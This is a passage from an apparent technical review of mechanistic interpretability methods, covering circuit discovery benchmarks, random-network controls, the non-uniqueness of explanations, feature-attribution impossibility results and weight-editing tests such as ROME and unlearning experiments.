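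testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection, that the results may depend on the texts used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, and rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour. It also proposes comparing a neuron-based prediction of the model's behaviour with one made from reading the prompt alone. A description such as "responds to Colorado" could pass a detection test on ordinary text and still add nothing to what the prompt already reveals.

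## Tests with known mechanisms and with random networks

Different attribution methods often select different parts of a model for the same task. In an ordinary language model nobody knows the true mechanism, so researchers usually check whether the selected parts, called a circuit, reproduce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to show why this is not enough. The input is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we set every node outside the circuit to 0, three circuits reproduce the output: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

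An intervention can distinguish these circuits. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes.

We could choose these interventions because we already knew the mechanism. Researchers use two kinds of control to test methods meant for unknown mechanisms. They run the method on a network whose mechanism they built themselves, to see which parts it misses or wrongly includes. They also run it on a network with random weights, to see how much it reports when there is no mechanism to find.

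### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows directly from the program. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformers can do. Operations on a single position become MLP blocks, and operations that combine positions become attention heads. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP block writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and a head that attends equally to all positions so far averages these numbers. On the tokens "x a x b", the results are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5.

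*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, there is no superposition, and the program uses only a small part of the activations. A method might find the circuit in such a model simply because the model contains so little else.

### Models with planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained transformers to carry out a prescribed circuit. They assigned each part of the circuit to a component of a new transformer and combined three losses:

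- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs.
- The interchange loss takes one part's value from another input, in both the circuit and the transformer, and penalises any difference between their outputs.
- The strictness loss takes the value of an unassigned component from another input and penalises any departure from the right answer.

InterpBench added the strictness loss to an existing method. Without it, the assigned components behaved correctly, but components outside the planted circuit still affected the output. The benchmark contains 86 models, 85 with circuits from compiled programs and one with a simplified indirect-object circuit.

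Replacing components outside the circuit with their averages did not change the output, but setting them to zero sometimes did. The strictness loss allows this because a component outside the circuit can still add the same constant on every input. So even a planted circuit is correct only for certain kinds of ablation.

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the models. They scored how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the model's other edges, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC did best overall, and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask, scored nearly as well when it masked edges. When it masked nodes, it was clearly worse than ACDC, which scored higher in about 74 percent of comparisons between randomly chosen results. Methods that keep or discard whole nodes are at a disadvantage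 on this test because they can't separate two edges that join the same kept nodes.

Edge attribution patching with a single gradient did poorly on the planted models, although it had mostly beaten ACDC on hand-traced circuits. These models have unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every interchange and strictness check. The low score may therefore be weak evidence of how well the method works on natural models.

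In other respects, the planted models resemble normally trained models more than compiled models do. Gupta and colleagues plotted one example in which the planted model's weights had nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained transformer. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and removed the nodes it rejected. The planted models' accuracies after removal followed those of normally trained models more closely than the compiled models' accuracies did.

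However, each planted model is tiny and performs only one algorithm, like the toy networks used to test weight decomposition. Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method fails on such models, it will not give faithful results on large ones. This argument is weaker when applied to methods that rely on gradients, because of the small gradients.

### Transformers trained with few connections

Another approach lets a model learn its own mechanism but makes that mechanism easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream.

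They then looked for circuits for 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node was a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or one entry of the residual stream that a component reads or writes. An edge was a single nonzero weight, a far finer unit than an edge between components. Circuits that reached a given loss were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well.

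The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies that mark's type. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit does not explain most of their connections.

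A circuit for closing nested lists led to a prediction about new inputs. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another head closes two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so long lists should cause errors. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. These failures support the proposed mechanism better than reproducing the original answers would, because the mechanism predicts them.

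These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparsity also makes it easier to explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models.

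To link sparse models to ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention layer and MLP block. Training also required runs that switched from one model to the other partway through to match the dense model's predictions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and added the translated change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the two models have corresponding representations, but the dense model may compute them differently.

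### Random networks as a control

*Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The equivalent test in interpretability is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism being studied because its weights are random.

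If the analysis gives the trained network some score, one can repeat it on B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The probes did so well on random networks because much of the information is already in the token embeddings and random layers do not destroy it,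 so comparing a probe with chance does not measure what the trained layers added.

Randomly initialised networks can also serve as a control for circuits. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) searched two speech models for small sets of weights and edges that could do a task. Circuits from randomly initialised networks did better than chance, but they were commonly about 10 percentage points less accurate than circuits from the trained networks, and up to 25 points less accurate. Choosing which random weights to keep is a form of training, so part of a circuit's accuracy can come from the search.

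Some methods find almost nothing in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models and repeated the search with random weights:

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Features above the threshold, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

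By contrast, *Dead Salmons* cites earlier work that used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in random transformers. The risk of false discoveries therefore depends on the method and on what counts as a discovery.

Passing this control shows that the method responds to something training created, but not that it credited the right parts. In the example with A and B, the circuit with only A would reproduce the trained network's output perfectly and probably beat most random networks, but leave out half the mechanism.

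### Explanations as statistical estimates

*Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation e then minimises

risk(e) = average over the questions of error(network's answer, e's answer)

For a circuit, the usual question is what the model outputs on a set of prompts, and the circuit's answer is what it outputs when everything else is ablated. Researchers see only a sample of prompts and interventions, so they should report how uncertain the estimate is. They should also report every explanation that ties for the lowest risk. More prompts reduce the uncertainty, but only new kinds of questions can break a tie like the one between A and B.

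Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but they must report the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already developed statistical tests for circuits. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

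- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt. Here the circuit had to win on between 40 and 60 percent of prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. To judge this, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from them, on the assumption that these extra edges were unnecessary.

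They applied the tests to two compiled programs and four circuits that people had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the full model and ignores the margin. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one with large errors passes if they put its score above the model's as often as below. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often either test would miss one.

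More flexible tests compare a circuit with random circuits. The indirect-object and year-completion circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. Both were also larger than necessary, since removing about half the edges of the year-completion circuit, or a fifth of the edges of the indirect-object circuit, did not make either less faithful.

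Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. For these two circuits, replacing the circuit's signals with values from contrasting prompts did more damage than replacing the signals of the entire model. Replacing them with zeros did not have this effect. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not enough on its own to establish that the circuit is right.

### Many accounts of one network

Researchers often hope that strict enough criteria will leave only one explanation of a mechanism. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence could determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether mechanisms are identifiable in this sense, using networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. The networks computed logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs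 is true.

In their first approach, they listed every possible circuit, kept those that reproduced the function perfectly, and then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In one network trained on XOR, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Their second approach started from candidate algorithms. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues searched for parts of the network whose values matched an algorithm's steps, even under interventions. More than one algorithm fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit several parts of it.

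*Dead Salmons* reports that there are many incompatible circuits even among the smallest, and that the same kind of search also found explanations for random networks. The full count of 85 may still overstate the disagreement, because some of those circuits may differ only by an unnecessary neuron.

Circuit searches in language models give varying results too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran edge attribution patching several times on the indirect-object task, changing only the names in the prompts, and got different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that repeated searches sample from a set of equally valid circuits. For copying repeated sequences, however, the connections that most of their circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. These shared connections may describe the mechanism better than any single circuit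 does.

The problem also arises when researchers compare several trained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally good models may rely on different inputs in a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them.

People often reply that an account can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard that requires an explanation only to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Whether a partial account meets this standard depends on its purpose. The circuit with only A is enough to predict the output, but not to disable the behaviour, because B would still produce it. Finding out which algorithm the network really uses requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.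 Asking more questions helps, because it can only reduce the number of accounts that answer all of them correctly.

### The impossibility theorem

Even when a method gives a unique score, the score may not answer the question a researcher has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a theorem about methods that assign credit to a model's inputs, such as pixels or a loan applicant's income. It applies to methods with two properties:

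- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this example and its average output on a baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values some distance from the example, and that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including simple piecewise linear ones. Neural networks generally meet the second condition.

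Suppose that a model has one input x, the example is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which is the same for these three functions:

| Shape of the function | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 and beyond | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and below | 1 | Output falls |

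A score of 1 therefore doesn't tell us what a small change in x would do. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs. For any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, some pair of models will behave differently near the example but get the same score. If we try to tell the behaviours apart from the score alone, then in the worst case

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity and sensitivity are the rates at which we correctly recognise each behaviour. A coin flip also achieves a sum of 1.

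This is a guarantee about the worst case, so the scores might still be informative for the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

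Integrated gradients divide the total difference in output between the baseline and the example among the inputs. The theorem doesn't show that this division is wrong, but it rules out using the division to infer what a small change to one input would do. The same reasoning applies inside a network if we treat one layer's activations as the inputs to the rest.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete, and they reliably describe the effects of small enough changes. Attribution patching also uses a gradient, but often for changes too large for this guarantee to hold.

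Running the model on the changes of interest also avoids the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent reliability, whether changing ten inputs by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. This assumes that the output can't change faster than a known rate. Activation patching is a direct test of this kind, but it covers only the replacements that researchers try.

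Arora and colleagues argue that Matryoshka Attribution also escapes the theorem. One reason is that it learns only an order of importance, so its scores don't have to sum to a particular total. Their main reason is that it directly optimises the task the researcher specifies, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But avoiding the theorem does not guarantee a correct account of the mechanism, as the method's inflated logit differences on *MIB* show.

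## Editing weights as a test of attribution

If researchers have attributed a behaviour to the right weights, changing those weights should change the behaviour as predicted and affect little else. Unlike tests with planted mechanisms, this test works on ordinary trained models.

A successful edit proves that the chosen weights can control the output, but not that they produced it before the edit, because other weights might control it equally well. A failed edit may mean that the attribution is wrong, but the researcher may also have given the right weights bad new values, or other components may have compensated for the change. Side effects don't prove the attribution wrong either, since correctly identified weights may also contribute to other outputs. A fair test therefore compares the weights identified by the attribution with other weights, using the best available edit for each.

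### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising with three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
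3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore a stored activation at one layer and token position.

The effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

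Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store a given fact.

### Writing a new fact

To test this account, they changed facts by editing one MLP block, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the block's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k, the activations of the block's neurons, into a value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* that stands for the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". The key is an average over short texts that end in the subject's name, and gradient descent finds the value. The new matrix is

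W′ = W + (v\* − W k\*) bᵀ / (b · k\*), where b = C⁻¹ k\*

C contains the average product of each pair of neuron activations on Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to b · k, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small for common keys.

Suppose that a block has two neurons, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k\* = (1, 1). An edit without C⁻¹ would change the output on a common key such as (10, 0) five times as much as at k\*, while an edit with C⁻¹ would change it about a tenth as much as at k\*.

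On 10,000 test questions, ROME raised the model's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2 to 99.8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so this result is weak evidence of where the model stores facts. Results on a harder set of false statements are better evidence, because ROME's edits carried over to rewordings and left other subjects unchanged, while each competing method did only one of these.

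### Where tracing points and where edits work

ROME's default layer came from traces averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing predicts the success of edits to individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. Many of the traces pointed outside the layers that people usually edit. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and computed

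rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, the score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
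| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 points. The clearest relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

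Both findings can be true because tracing shows where activations carry information about the fact in a particular run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override that information. Suppose that the MLP blocks around layer 18 add 4 to the logit of "Seattle" and the block at layer 6 adds nothing. Tracing would point to layer 18, but an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" would still change the answer.

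Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They find this explanation puzzling, however, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, so the place where information enters the residual stream should matter.

Tracing has been a better guide to which token position and type of component to edit than to which layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and editing pointed to early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

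A trace can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". If a single layer stored the fact, that layer would be the same for every wording. Some editing work still relies on tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the seven neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect.

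### Equally good edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared the best edits they could find at different places in a model. They first used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, to reproduce an earlier result about truthfulness. The earlier method selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful and worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones.

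The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected set worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but editing a random set often worked just as well. The first comparison had evidently favoured the selected heads because its vectors suited them better. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective alone. None of the five distinguished true answers from false ones well.

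This result covers only one behaviour in one model, but it shows that a successful edit to a component does not prove that the behaviour is located there. This is true even of very small edits, since editing any one of several attention heads on its own worked.

### An association in a spare neuron

An edit can succeed even when the model has no existing mechanism for the behavior. Oskin installed arbitrary associations of the form "after token A, say token B" in his GPT-2-style model by repurposing the neuron with the smallest activations on ordinary text. He set the neuron's read row to the layer's typical input when the current token is A, measured relative to other tokens. He set its write column to the unembedding direction of B, so that the neuron raises B's logit when it activates. The method involves no tracing or training.

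Oskin ran 1,176 trials with seven token pairs, all twelve layers and seven strengths, and made the same kind of edit to single channels of attention heads. These are the results at the weakest strength that worked:

| Place of the edit | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare neuron | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 | 3.173 → 3.181 |
| Attention channel | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1,142 | 3.173 → 3.501 |

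The neuron edit raised the loss by 0.25%, compared with about 10% for the attention channel edit. The attention channel mixes in other positions, which dilutes the signal from A, so the edit there has to be about eight times as strong.

To see how depth affects an edit, Oskin added vectors directly to the residual stream before different layers and compared each vector with the change it produced at the end of the model. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 (counting from 0). For vectors added before layer 11, the last, it was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of vector. Early additions also spread more to other token positions. When vectors were added before layer 0, the change at those positions was 40 percent as large as at the edited positions, compared with 4 percent for layer 11.

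Later layers therefore preserve an edit better, with one exception. Directions that represent output tokens survived less well when he added them before the last layer than one layer earlier, so he placed several of his later edits at layer 10. Early edits could still work, since the neuron edit took effect at every depth through layer 8.

Oskin also compared the spare neuron with ROME's formula at layer 10. Bringing B into the top ten raised the loss by 0.0016 nats with the neuron and by 0.0681 nats with a version of the formula that skips gradient descent. The full method brought B to first place but raised the loss by 0.611 nats. Removing C⁻¹ from the formula promoted B seventy times as far in places where A did not occur, which confirms that this factor protects other text. The comparison covers links between two tokens, which are simpler than facts that must still hold when the text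 is reworded.

A more demanding experiment used neurons that the model had trained for itself. Oskin took the direction that a neuron at layer 10 reads, added it to the stream at layer 8, and checked whether the token that the neuron promotes became more likely. In one case, the token "around" rose from rank 1,116 to 32. With the neuron's output removed, the same addition moved it only from 981 to 869, so about 90 percent of the effect went through that neuron:

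1 − (981 − 869) / (1,116 − 32) = 0.90

The figure for twelve neurons was 86 percent. The experiment provides better evidence than a successful edit alone because it tests a path predicted from the weights. However, it shows what a neuron can do when artificially activated, and the model may use that neuron differently on ordinary text.

### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece of their four-layer model's original weights to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after ":". Changing the model's response to every colon would also have affected the many other uses of colons.

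Their decomposition of the weights contained six subcomponents in the third MLP block that activate mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They picked one and replaced its write direction by hand with

−α u_o / ‖u_o‖

where u_o is the unembedding direction of "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives raise the logit of "o". Its read direction stayed the same.

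For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (small learned changes) on the same matrix. Training rewarded predicting "o" after the first character of an emoticon and penalised changes to the predictions on the 20 tokens before and after it. They measured side effects on these surrounding tokens and on all text where the subcomponent was unimportant.

| Adapter's training examples | Surrounding tokens | All other text |
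|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter better | Manual edit better |
| 947 | Adapter better | Adapter better |

The manual edit thus had an advantage only when training examples were scarce and the test text was unlike them. The adapters also relied on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples. Bushnaq and colleagues call this case "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They suggest that a better write direction might reduce the side effects, because the one they used also affects the layer between the edit and the output.

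The result supports the claim that the subcomponent's read direction detects emoticons. It provides no evidence about what the subcomponent originally wrote, because the edit discarded the original write direction. The other five subcomponents were still present, so the new signal may have outweighed theirs.

### When the right weights are known

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew in advance which weights would store which information. They continued training two language models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on text that included personal details of fictional people. They divided these people into six groups and let text about each group change only that group's random 5 percent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

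The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and measured how well each method targeted those groups' weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen non-target weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the correct target weights scored 0.915. Yet the edited model's outputs suggested that the existing method had removed the addresses almost as well.

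The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models on details of other fictional people and then asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times each. The model edited at the known weights produced the fewest. Two methods that first locate the relevant parts of the model, one of them derived from ROME, left many addresses recoverable. For numerical details, however, the best existing method was as resistant as editing the known weights.

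These experiments show that an edit can change the output convincingly while largely missing the weights that store the information. They also suggest that an edit's resistance to relearning is better evidence that it targeted the right weights than its immediate success. But storing information in random, separate sets of weights is artificial, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally.

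Editing weights at the correct location may still cause side effects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and removal methods fixed and varied only the model. Models whose representations were more separate consistently lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

### Precision at different granularities

The edits also differ in the unit they change:

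| Unit | Example | What confines the edit | Evidence on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | ROME | One input direction, adjusted for common text | 0.0681 nats to reach the top ten in Oskin's test |
| Neuron | Oskin's spare neuron | One read row and one write column | 0.0016 nats in the same test |
| Rank-one piece | Emoticon edit | One learned read direction | More than an adapter trained on 947 examples |
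| Scattered weights | Boglioni and colleagues' known weights | A list of permitted entries | Most other people's details kept |

Only the first two rows come from the same model and task, so the table does not establish a general ranking. The spare neuron also had an unusual advantage because the model hardly used it, whereas editing a heavily used neuron would disrupt its existing functions. Knowledge Neurons, a method described in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), carries that risk because it uses integrated gradients to find neurons that support a fact, then suppresses or amplifies them. The risk is greater for whole heads and MLP blocks, since Li and Subramani found that many of them belong to the circuits for several tasks.

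The number of weights an edit changes is a poor measure of its precision. A rank-one edit can alter every entry of a matrix and have no effect on inputs perpendicular to its read direction, while changing a single entry affects every input that activates the corresponding column. Changing a small set of scattered weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. Arora and colleagues found that restoring about 1 percent of a fine-tuned model's weights to their earlier values undid a trained behaviour.
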